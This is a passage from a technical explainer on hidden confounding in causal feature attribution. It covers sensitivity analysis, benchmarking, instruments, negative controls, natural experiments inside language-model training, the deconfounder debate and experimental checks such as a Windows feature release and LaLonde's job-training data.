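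Robustness values in real data are often much lower. Hait calculates a value of 0.139 for the effect of violence on attitudes towards peace in a survey of refugees from Darfur. The value is 0.076 if the confounder only has to make the result lose statistical significance.

Balgi and colleagues use one parameter instead of two: the correlation ρ between the hidden influences on the feature and those on the outcome. In the discount example, ρ = 0 gives the fitted slope of −1.0, ρ = −0.52 gives an effect of zero, and the true value, ρ = −0.67, gives the true effect of 0.5. Their method uses a neural network to extend this to nonlinear relations. It assumes the hidden influences follow a Gaussian copula, an assumption that observational data can't test.

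Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues extended the variance formula to machine-learning models. Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) present the result in *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML*:

bias² = ρ² · C_Y² · C_D² · S².

This is the general bound that Lin and colleagues adapted for text, with S in place of σν. C_Y² is the share of the remaining variance in the outcome that the hidden variable explains, whether or not the relation is linear. C_D² equals R²_D/(1 − R²_D), where R²_D measures how much the hidden variable improves the prediction of the feature. Leaving the hidden variable out causes errors in both models, and ρ now measures how closely those errors are related. Analysts usually set ρ² to 1, the worst case.

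The exact definition of R²_D depends on which effect is being estimated. For the average effect of a binary feature, it compares the average of 1/Var(X) with and without knowledge of the hidden variable. In the mirror image of model B, the variance of X is 0.25 overall and 0.09 once we know the hidden variable. The average of 1/Var(X) is therefore 4 without the hidden variable and 11.1 with it, so R²_D = (11.1 − 4)/11.1 = 0.64 and C_D² = 1.78. C_Y² = 1 because the hidden variable determines Y. S² is 0.09 × 4 = 0.36. The bias is √(1.78 × 0.36) = 0.8, which equals the whole association. The robustness value of the running table is about 0.71.

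In model B, U determines X, so positivity fails. R²_D is therefore 1, and the formula gives no finite limit on the bias, although the bias is only 0.8. The formula also doesn't use the fact that Y lies between 0 and 1.

### Comparing with measured covariates

Few people can intuitively judge whether a hidden variable could explain 5% of the remaining variance in an outcome, so benchmarking compares the hidden variable with a measured covariate. The analyst leaves the covariate out, repeats the estimate, and records how much predictive power the models of the feature and the outcome lose. The sensitivity analysis then assumes that the hidden variable has the same strength as that covariate, or a multiple of it.

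Bach and colleagues illustrate this with a case from the travel site Booking.com. The company wanted to know whether adding another product to a hotel booking, such as a taxi transfer, causes customers to book more accommodation over the following six months. It couldn't run an experiment that forced products on customers. The main worry was loyalty, which the data captured only partly. Loyal customers may buy more extras and come back more often anyway.

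The original analysis covered more than 20 million trips, but the published numbers come from a simulation in which the true effect is 0.070 extra bookings per customer who added a product.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Estimate from double machine learning | 0.123 (95% interval 0.107 to 0.139) |
| Robustness value | 5.4% |
| Robustness value, allowing for sampling error | 4.8% |
| Range if the hidden variable is as strong as membership | 0.084 to 0.162 |
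| The same, allowing for sampling error | 0.071 to 0.176 |

They chose membership status and level as the benchmark because these resemble loyalty. Membership explained 11% of the remaining variance in later bookings, which is more than the robustness value, but only 0.3% of the remaining variance in the feature, so a confounder this strong could not account for the whole estimated effect. The conclusion that the effect is positive is correct, but the true effect lies just outside even the widest range, because the estimate was 0.053 too high and the benchmark allowed for a bias of only 0.039.

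In the company's real data, the lower end of the range became negative when the hidden confounder was assumed to be as strong as all the measures of loyalty together. The analysts and the company's experts judged a confounder that strong implausible and concluded that the effect was fairly robust. They may be right, but their conclusion depends on that judgement.

Benchmarking is informative only if the hidden variable resembles the measured one, and nothing in the data guarantees that it does. Zhang and Small give the example of a 1976 study of vitamin C co-written by the chemist Linus Pauling. It compared 100 terminal cancer patients who took the vitamin with 1,000 similar patients who did not. Those who took it lived about 210 days on average, and the others about 50. The researchers had matched patients on age, sex and type of tumour, among other things, but not on the stage of the disease,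 and benchmarking against age or sex would have revealed nothing about it. There was also evidence that doctors had declared the vitamin C patients terminally ill much earlier. Randomised trials later found no effect.

Benchmarking works better when the analyst has a particular hidden variable in mind. Zhang and Small consider a study in which girls who lost a sibling got 0.52 fewer years of education on average. The data did not record whether the sibling had been disabled, which might affect both the death and the surviving girl's schooling. Having a mother who first gave birth as a teenager was associated with 0.23 fewer years. If a sibling's disability lowers schooling by no more than that, it can't explain the whole 0.52-year gap, even if every sibling who died was disabled and no other sibling was. The comparison is inconclusive with sampling error included, because the confidence intervals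 overlap. The one for the mother's teenage birth extends to 0.38 years, and the one for the sibling's death starts at 0.34.

Hait applies several methods to data on 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had a catheter inserted into the right side of the heart. After adjustment, 30-day mortality was 6.3 percentage points higher with the catheter than without it. The table shows how strongly a hidden binary variable would have to be associated with death, measured as an odds ratio, to change this result.

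| Share with the hidden variable (catheter / no catheter) | Interval includes zero | Effect falls to 2 per 100 | Effect disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 20% | 8.93 | 14.02 | 704 |
| 40% / 20% | 2.86 | 3.39 | 6.37 |
| 50% / 20% | 2.02 | 2.26 | 3.35 |

An effect may become too small to matter to a doctor long before it reaches zero, so Hait recommends choosing a practical threshold as well. The threshold of 2 deaths per 100 used here is only an illustration. The measured binary covariates had odds ratios from about 0.7 to 1.4, well short of the 3.39 in the second row, but Hait warns that a hidden variable could be stronger than any measured one.

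The E-value for the same data is 1.70 and the robustness value is 0.062. Neither can be compared directly with 6.37. The E-value is a risk ratio that allows for the worst-case distribution of the hidden variable, whereas 6.37 applies to one particular distribution.

### Which measured covariates matter most?

*ConfoundingSHAP* can help the analyst choose a benchmark. It treats the estimate adjusted for all covariates as correct and calculates the bias that remains when the analyst adjusts only for a set S of them. The value function is minus this bias, so the Shapley values add up to the bias of the raw comparison. In model C, Z is the only covariate, so its Shapley value is the whole gap of 0.4 between the raw difference and the adjusted effect.

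In ten simulated datasets with 17 covariates, the method ranked the five true confounders highest. In data from a randomised HIV trial, where there should be no confounding, the values were close to zero. In the catheter data, it gave a large value to a score for illness severity and a value near zero to the patient's ID number, which the researchers had included as a check.

These results depend on the full set of covariates being the right one to adjust for. In the M-bias example, the same calculation would attribute 0.2 of "confounding" to the collider Z, although adjusting for Z creates the bias. Each covariate's value is also an average over adjustment sets, so a covariate that removes bias in one set and adds it in another may get a value of zero.

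### Asking language models

Judging what a hidden confounder could be and how strong it could be takes knowledge of the subject. Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, tested whether language models can help. They gave ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the details of four published health studies, including the measured confounders and the estimated effects. They asked each model to calculate 11 E-values without seeing the formula, judge whether hidden confounding could explain each result, and suggest three possible confounders per study.

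Three of the models matched every published E-value, while DeepSeek's values were off by up to 0.23. DeepSeek also answered "possibly" for all 11 results when asked whether hidden confounding could explain them. The other three models generally rated hidden confounding a less likely explanation when the E-value was higher. They rated it unlikely for a link between industrial pollutants and high blood pressure, which had an E-value of 4.25, and mostly answered "highly likely" when the E-value was below 1.4.

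The verdicts therefore add little to the E-values, but the suggested confounders could be more useful. For a study of smoking and lung scarring, all four models proposed exposure to dust or other hazards at work, and genetic susceptibility, neither of which the study had measured. Xiang and colleagues themselves judged all the suggestions plausible, without comparing them to a list from independent experts. At least one is doubtful, because for a study of Alzheimer's drugs, Gemini suggested adherence to treatment, which comes after the choice of drug and so looks more like a mediator than a confounder. The test also didn't cover how strong the suggested confounders were likely to be, which a sensitivity analysis requires.

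### What to report with a feature attribution

A single robustness value isn't enough to interpret an attribution for an outcome in the world. For the linear discount example, with 10,000 customers, a useful report might look like this:

| Item | Discount example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Do-Shapley value for a customer whose discount is one unit above average: −1.0 |
| Sampling error | 95% interval from −1.03 to −0.97 |
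| Assumed graph | The discount affects renewal, and product need may affect both |
| Strength that removes the attribution | 45% of the variance in discounts and 45% of the remaining variance in renewal |
| A stronger scenario | With 50% and 82%, the attribution becomes 0.5 |
| Benchmark | The same shares for a measured feature, such as monthly usage, with reasons for thinking that product need is no stronger |

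If a decision depends on the ranking of two features, the report should also give the confounder strength that would reverse the ranking. That may be much less than the strength that would bring either attribution to zero.

With several features, a separate parameter for each one is not enough, because Shapley values also depend on what happens when features are changed together. With two features, let b₁, b₂ and b₁₂ be the biases in the estimated v({1}), v({2}) and v({1,2}). The bias in the first feature's attribution is

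½b₁ + ½(b₁₂ − b₂),

and b₁₂ doesn't follow from b₁ and b₂. Suppose X1 and X2 each equal a hidden variable U plus noise, Y equals 3U plus noise, and U and all the noise terms are independent with variance 1. Neither feature affects Y. For a case where both features are 1, an analyst who ignores U gets b₁ = b₂ = 1.5. It might seem that b₁₂ should be 3, but it is 2, because the two features partly carry the same information about U. Each attribution is too high by 1.0. An analyst who added the separate biases would put the error at 1.5.

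The joint bias can be large even when neither feature is confounded by itself. Let X1 and U be independent fair coins, let X2 be 1 when X1 and U differ and 0 when they match, and let Y equal U. Each feature alone is independent of U, so any parameter that measures the link between U and a single feature would show no confounding. But the two features together determine U. When both are 1, U must be 0, so the estimated v({1,2}) is 0, while the true value is 0.5. Each feature therefore gets an attribution of −0.25 instead of zero.

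With many features, there are too many sets to choose a parameter for each. It is more practical to specify one model of the hidden variable, including how it relates to the features jointly and to the outcome, and derive every v(S) from it. An analyst could do this with a trained causal model like those of Parafita and colleagues, by fixing the hidden variable's links under several scenarios and recalculating all the attributions for each.

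Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, do something similar in an audit of a credit model on 10,000 synthetic applicants. They measure the share of decisions that would change if an applicant's gender changed and affected the decision only through forbidden paths. This share is 43% in a version with direct discrimination. They then add a binary hidden confounder and refit the model at several confounder strengths. Even at the greatest strength, the lower confidence limit is about 21%, far above their threshold of 5%. They describe the confounder's strength with a single number and leave confounders with several dimensions to future work. The analysis also assumes the rest of the graph is correct. When they left out the direct arrow from gender to the decision, the estimated share fell to 1.2%.

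## Can natural experiments or real experiments expose hidden confounding?

Sensitivity analysis shows how much a confounder of a given strength would change the estimate, but not how strong the real one is. Finding that out requires outside information, such as a change in the feature that is unrelated to the confounder, or another variable that the confounder also affects. The table lists four sources of such information for the subscription company that wants to know whether discounts raise renewal. Each source requires a few specific causal claims rather than a full causal graph, and someone who knows the business has to defend those claims.

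| Source | Example | Claims it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | A promotion in randomly chosen months | The promotion shares no cause with renewal and affects it only through the discount |
| Negative control | Usage before anyone offered a discount | The discount cannot affect earlier usage, but product need does |
| Several environments | Sales offices with different discount rules | The offices differ in how they set discounts, not in what determines renewal |
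| Cut-off or staggered change | A discount that starts at the 100th order, or that some regions introduce first | Nothing else changes at the 100th order; without the discount, renewal would follow the same trend in every region |

### Instruments

In an earlier version of the linear discount example, a randomly timed promotion W also affected the discount:

X = −U + W + h

Y = 0.5X + 3U + e.

Adjusting for W doubled the bias, but W gives the right answer when the analyst uses it as an instrument. W is independent of product need U and of the noise e, so it varies together with renewal only because it changes the discount. Therefore Cov(W, Y) = 0.5 · Cov(W, X), and

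effect = Cov(W, Y) / Cov(W, X) = 1/2 = 0.5.

If the promotion is either on or off, the ratio is the difference in average renewal divided by the difference in average discount. Suppose the discount averages 12% and renewal is 60% in promotion months, compared with 8% and 58% in other months. Renewal rises by 2 points when the discount rises by 4, so each point of discount adds half a point of renewal, and the analyst can calculate this without measuring product need.

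The ratio is wrong if the promotion affects renewal in any other way. Suppose the email announcing it also reminds customers to renew, which adds 1 point to the renewal rate. Renewal then rises by 3 points and the ratio is 0.75. The same reminder causes a larger error if the instrument is weak. If the promotion had raised discounts by only 1 point, the ratio would be 1.5, three times the true effect.

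The effect of a feature may vary from case to case. Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist showed in 1994 that, for an on/off feature, the ratio then gives the average effect among the cases whose feature the instrument changes, as long as it changes them all in the same direction. This average excludes customers who would get a discount anyway.

Good instruments are scarce. *IV Co-Scientist* (2026) notes that plausible ones often don't appear in the data, so someone has to think of them. It uses a team of language-model agents to propose, criticise and refine candidates. This may help researchers come up with instruments, but the data can rarely confirm that an instrument affects the outcome only through the feature.

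### Negative controls and proxies

A negative control is an outcome that the feature can't affect but the hidden confounder can. Suppose there is no promotion, so X = −U + h, and the company recorded each customer's usage before the discount, N = 2U + noise. All the noise terms have variance 1. The slope of earlier usage on the discount is −2/2 = −1.0. The discount can't affect earlier usage, so this slope exposes the confounding. A slope of zero would be less conclusive, because the test misses any confounder that doesn't affect earlier usage.

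To correct the estimate as well, the analyst must know how much more strongly product need affects renewal than it affects usage. Here the ratio is 1.5. The fitted slope for renewal is −1.0, and subtracting 1.5 × (−1.0) from it gives the true effect, 0.5.

A second proxy can supply that ratio. Let Z = U + noise be a survey answer about product need that the sales staff never see. Regressing each outcome on the discount and the survey answer gives

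renewal = −0.50X + 1.00Z

usage = −0.67X + 0.67Z.

The survey answer has no effect of its own on either outcome, so its two coefficients differ only because product need matters more for renewal. Their ratio is 1.00/0.67 = 1.5, so the corrected estimate is −0.50 − 1.5 × (−0.67) = 0.5. Adjusting for the survey answer without this correction would have left the estimate at −0.5, because a noisy measure of a confounder removes only part of the bias.

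### Several environments

Suppose a second sales office sets discounts more erratically, so that h has a variance of 4 instead of 1. The fitted slope there is 0.5 − 3/5 = −0.1, compared with −1.0 in the first office. If discounts had the same effect in both offices and there were no hidden confounder, the slopes would be equal.

The difference between the offices can also reveal the effect. In each office, Cov(X, Y) = b · Var(X) + k, where b is the effect and k is the part that comes from product need. The first office gives −2.0 = 2b + k and the second gives −0.5 = 5b + k. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 3b = 1.5, so b = 0.5. This works only if k is the same in both offices, meaning that staff respond to product need in the same way and that product need affects renewal equally. Two offices with identical discount rules would have the same wrong slope, so matching slopes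 don't rule out confounding.

In 2016 Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen used the idea to search for direct causes. Their method looks for sets of features whose relation to the outcome stays the same in every environment. The basic version assumes no hidden confounders. If the method finds no such set, that is a sign that some assumption has failed.

### Natural experiments inside language models

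Language model training involves staggered changes and cut-offs, and researchers know far more about how the treatment was assigned there than they would in a social programme.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, wanted to know how much training on a text improves a model's ability to predict that same text. A model that has seen the text offers no direct view of how it would have done otherwise. They used difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time:

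effect = (change for trained texts) − (change for held-out texts).

If the average log-probability of the trained texts rises by 12 between two checkpoints and that of the held-out texts rises by 9, the estimated effect is 3. The design assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have improved equally without the training, and no anticipation, meaning that training on a text has no effect before it happens. The groups can start at different levels, which is useful because developers sometimes remove duplicates from the training data but not from the held-out data.

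Lesci and colleagues applied this to Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They scored 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 checkpoints. Larger models memorised more and for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. Memorisation of many texts had faded by the end of the first pass through the data, and it was strongest for the most recent texts. The pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model could be predicted from the pattern in the 410-million-parameter model. Because Pythia's developers shuffled the training data, the parallel-trends assumption is unusually credible here.

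In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025), the same team used the cut-off in a tokeniser's vocabulary, the fixed set of pieces into which it splits text. Common algorithms build this vocabulary one piece at a time, which ranks the pieces, and the developer stops at some number such as 32,000. Comparing pieces inside the vocabulary with those outside would be confounded, because the ones inside tend to be more frequent, but pieces ranked just before and just after the cut-off should be nearly alike.

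This is a regression discontinuity design. It assumes that without the cut-off, the average outcome would change smoothly with rank, so any jump there is the effect. For a model with 57 million parameters, the researchers fitted a line with a jump to a window of 5,000 pieces around rank 32,000. Strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72, and the estimate for the same strings if they had been outside it was −10.60. The gap of 2.88 means being in the vocabulary made a string about 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the gap was about 1, or a factor of 2.7.

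The estimate was unstable with windows of fewer than 500 pieces but settled with at least 1,000 on each side. Strictly, it applies only to pieces near the cut-off. The researchers also had to train their own models, because developers rarely publish which pieces would have come next in the ranking.

Anyone who can retrain a model can run a real experiment. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) edited training documents and retrained model checkpoints on them to test earlier findings that linked a model's knowledge and gender bias to which words occur together in its training data. Their results supplement those findings, but also show that existing methods for identifying relevant documents don't fully explain a model's knowledge or bias.

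Selecting datasets that happen to have a given property can mislead. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) considers models trained on strings from randomly chosen automata, which are simple rule-based generators. Selecting datasets with some property also selects the automata that tend to produce it, and the automaton itself affects the model's score. Changing the generation process so that every automaton produces data with the property removes this confounding.

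### Can many features stand in for a hidden confounder?

All these designs need a lucky circumstance or a deliberate intervention. In *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, Wang and Blei (2018) proposed a method that needs neither, as long as there are many features. Few methods come closer to estimating effects from a wide table of features without a graph.

Their example is a film producer who wants to know how much each actor adds to revenue. Genre is a confounder, since action films hire certain actors and also earn more. If genre is missing from the data, it still leaves a trace, because actors who suit the same genre appear together. The method, called the deconfounder, has three steps:

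1. Fit a factor model, in which a hidden variable for each film explains why some actors appear together, so that the actors are independent once this variable is known.
2. Estimate the hidden variable for each film from its cast.
3. Adjust for that estimate as if it were the missing confounder.

An analyst can check the first step against the data. The method also assumes that no hidden confounder affects only one actor. This assumption can't be checked, though Wang and Blei argued that it is weaker than assuming no hidden confounders.

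D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, showed that these assumptions aren't enough. A small case in the spirit of his first counterexample has three features, each equal to a hidden variable U plus noise, where U and the noise terms are normally distributed with variance 1. Compare two equations for the outcome:

Y = 3U + noise with variance 1

Y = 0.75(X1 + X2 + X3) + noise with variance 3.25.

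The features have no effect in the first and all the effect in the second, yet both produce exactly the same data. The factor model is also the same in both, since it describes only how U relates to the features. The features contain no information about how strongly U affects the outcome. The third step doesn't help, because the best estimate of U is (X1 + X2 + X3)/4, and a regression can't separate the effect of the features from that of an exact linear combination of them.

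Adding more features doesn't solve the problem. With 100 features, raising each by one unit doesn't change Y in the first model but changes it by 2.97 in the matching second model. D'Amour proved that when there is confounding, the features' effects can't be identified without assumptions about the form of the outcome equation, even if the way the features depend on U can be determined exactly from the features' data. If there are enough features to determine U completely, positivity fails, because each value of U occurs only with the combinations of features that imply it.

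Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019), in *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"*, added that the substitute might include variables that shouldn't be adjusted for. If one medicine leads doctors to prescribe another, a variable that makes the two independent has to include something on the path between them, and adjusting for it removes part of the first medicine's effect. The substitute could also include a collider. They accepted that the approach can work when the features and the outcome share a known kind of structure. In genetics, for example, common ancestry affects both thousands of genetic variants and the trait.

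In their reply, also titled *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2019), Wang and Blei conceded that the method needs assumptions, increases variance, and isn't suitable for features that cause one another, but maintained that its foundations were intact. After the critics published *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020), Wang and Blei responded with two new assumptions in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (2020). The critics agreed that these assumptions are enough for a factor model to control confounding, but said that they create new problems for the original theorems. *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2019) is more favorable to the method, but also concludes that it can't identify effects without further restrictions, which may severely limit its use.

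The critics are right about the central claim, as the two equations above show. But *Multiple Causes* (Wang and Blei, 2019) usefully points out that some features can serve as proxies when estimating the effects of others. Suppose someone knows that X3 has no effect on Y. Its coefficient of 0.75 must then come entirely from U. Because U has the same link to all three features, it also accounts for the 0.75 on X1 and X2, so they have no effect either. No number of extra features could establish this without that causal knowledge.

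### A software release with a known answer

It is easiest to judge whether adjustment works in practice when someone has also run an experiment. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) studies a new Windows feature that Microsoft released in two ways at once. For two weeks in December 2022, Microsoft switched the feature on for a random 2.6% of 435,170 devices. In a separate sample of 445,286 similar devices, 4.5% of users had turned it on themselves. These volunteers used their devices about 40% more than other users, and 69% of them were "highly engaged", compared with 45% of other users.

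Young and Dillon looked at two outcomes, whose exact nature Microsoft keeps confidential. One is a general measure of device performance. The other is a yes-or-no measure that the feature was designed to change, and it was "yes" for 98.6% of devices without the feature. The measured covariates included usage, manufacturer, region and the user's typical activities.

| | General performance | Targeted outcome |
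|---|---|---|
| Effect in the experiment | +0.21 | −43 points |
| Raw difference among volunteers and others | +1.21 | −53 points |
| Best estimate after adjustment | +0.21 | −54 points |
| Robustness value | 1.3% | 74.8% |

For general performance, adjustment removed nearly all of the bias, and five estimators came close to the experimental answer, but only with careful preparation. Young and Dillon first dropped the 32% of devices whose users were almost certain not to adopt the feature, then tuned the prediction models and averaged over 50 versions of each. A random forest, a common machine-learning method, gave an estimate of −55 instead of 0.21 when left at its default settings. Other poorly fitting models did no better than the raw difference. The estimate was generally closer to the truth when the models predicted adoption and performance better. This is useful because an analyst can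 measure predictive accuracy without an experiment.

The match is less exact than it looks, because the standard errors are 0.08 for the experiment and 0.06 for the adjusted estimate, so a bias of almost 0.2 could go unnoticed. In the experiment, 11.5% of the devices that received the feature were also in the low-engagement group, compared with 15.2% of the others. This gap slightly exceeds the rule-of-thumb limit that Young and Dillon use, though they still count the experiment as passing the balance test. A random draw of about 11,500 devices would almost never produce such a gap. Without adjustment, the experimental effect across all the devices would be 0.43, so the benchmark relies partly on the same kind of adjustment that it is meant to test.

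For the targeted outcome, every method's estimate stayed near the raw difference and overstated the effect by about 11 points. Young and Dillon suspect a hidden confounder. If the feature also lowers the outcome by 43 points for users who opted in, then only about 88% of them would have recorded a "yes" without it, compared with 98.6% of other users. Or the feature may have a stronger effect on the people who choose it. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because it included only devices whose users hadn't opted in.

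In the sensitivity analysis, the robustness values made the correct estimate, for general performance, look fragile and the wrong one, for the targeted outcome, look solid. These values measure how easily a confounder could bring an estimate to zero. The effect on general performance is only about 0.03 standard deviations, so even a weak confounder could cancel it. The effect on the targeted outcome is so large that an error of 11 points leaves it far from zero. The analysis correctly supported the conclusion that the feature strongly reduces the targeted outcome, but it did not reveal the error in the size of the reduction.

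An analyst who cared about the size of the effect could have learned more by choosing an error large enough to matter and asking how much confounding would produce it. In the formula for the bias, an error of 11 points requires only a fifth of the combined confounder strength, C_Y · C_D, that an error of 54 points requires. The analyst could also have seen from the prediction models that the measured covariates were unlikely to include the main confounders of the targeted outcome. Among devices with the feature, these covariates predicted that outcome barely better than chance, with a score of 0.54 where 0.5 is guessing.

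Young and Dillon also ran a placebo check, comparing untreated devices in the two samples, and found no detectable difference in either outcome. This supports the claim that the samples are similar, but it doesn't test whether volunteers differ from everyone else.

The observational data did rank groups of devices correctly. In the experiment, the average effect on the targeted outcome ranged from −23 to −46 points across groups. The observational estimates for the same groups ranged from −41 to −56, in the same order. A company could have used them to identify which devices the feature affects most, even though every estimate overstated the size of the effect.

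### LaLonde's comparison, four decades on

Economists have argued about this kind of test since 1986, when Robert LaLonde used an American job-training experiment to check the statistical methods of the day. He kept the people who had received training but replaced the experiment's control group with people from national surveys. According to *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024), training raised yearly earnings in the experiment by $886 for men and $851 for women, but the survey-based estimates varied widely and were often large and negative. The groups were hardly comparable, since the men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 in 1975 and those in the surveys had earned about $14,000 or $19,000, depending on the survey.

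In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a more hopeful conclusion. They used a subset of the men with an extra year of earnings data, and compared trainees only with similar people. Imbens and Xu repeated the analysis with ten modern methods. The experimental effect in this subset is $1,794. With one survey as the comparison group, the raw difference is −$8,497, but several of the adjusted estimates are close to the experimental effect. With the other survey, the adjusted estimates range from $4 to $2,420, and all of them turned negative after Imbens and Xu removed people without a good match. Young and Dillon's procedure gave similar results for the first survey and similarly mixed results for the second.

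Imbens and Xu then ran a negative control test using earnings in 1975, before the training began, so the true effect is zero. The experiment gives an estimate close to zero, but every estimate based on survey data was large and negative, even with the survey that had closely matched the experiment. Either earlier earnings are an important confounder, which the main analysis did adjust for, or the groups differ in something unmeasured, such as perseverance. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, so the close match may be partly luck, and without the experiment nobody would have known which survey to trust.

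Some datasets pass such a test. Imbens and Xu also examined a study of how lottery winnings affect later earnings. The study had six years of pre-lottery earnings for each player, and the placebo estimates supported the assumption of no hidden confounding.

A small experiment can also contribute directly to the estimate. *Cross-Validated Causal Inference* (2025) combines experimental and observational data using a weight from 0 (only the experiment) to 1 (only the observational data), and tests the method on LaLonde's data.

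### From one feature to the others

Even if an experiment on one feature agrees with the observational estimate, it is risky to trust the estimates for all the other features. In the software study, the observational approach succeeded for one outcome but not the other, although both involved the same devices, opt-in decision and covariates.

Using a test of one feature to support the estimate for another is harder to justify, because the other feature has its own causes. In the simulated subscription data, sales calls are random, so an experiment on them would confirm the estimate from a model that uses only calls. The experiment would not reveal that the estimate for discounts has the wrong sign. A successful test on one feature supports the estimate for another only if we can argue that the same measured variables account for how both features are set.

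Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If a well-run experiment on discounts contradicts the observational estimate, either a hidden confounder biased the estimate or the two populations differ. Estimates for other features that the same staff set for the same reasons also become suspect.

Even a perfect experiment on one feature doesn't give that feature's do-Shapley value. With two features, the value depends on v({1}), v({2}) and v({1,2}), so the company would need one group of customers for whom it sets only the discount, another for whom it sets only ad spending, and a third for whom it sets both. Ten features would need 1,023 groups to explain a single case. The company could instead randomise only the one or two features it might change and report their effects directly, which would need far fewer groups.
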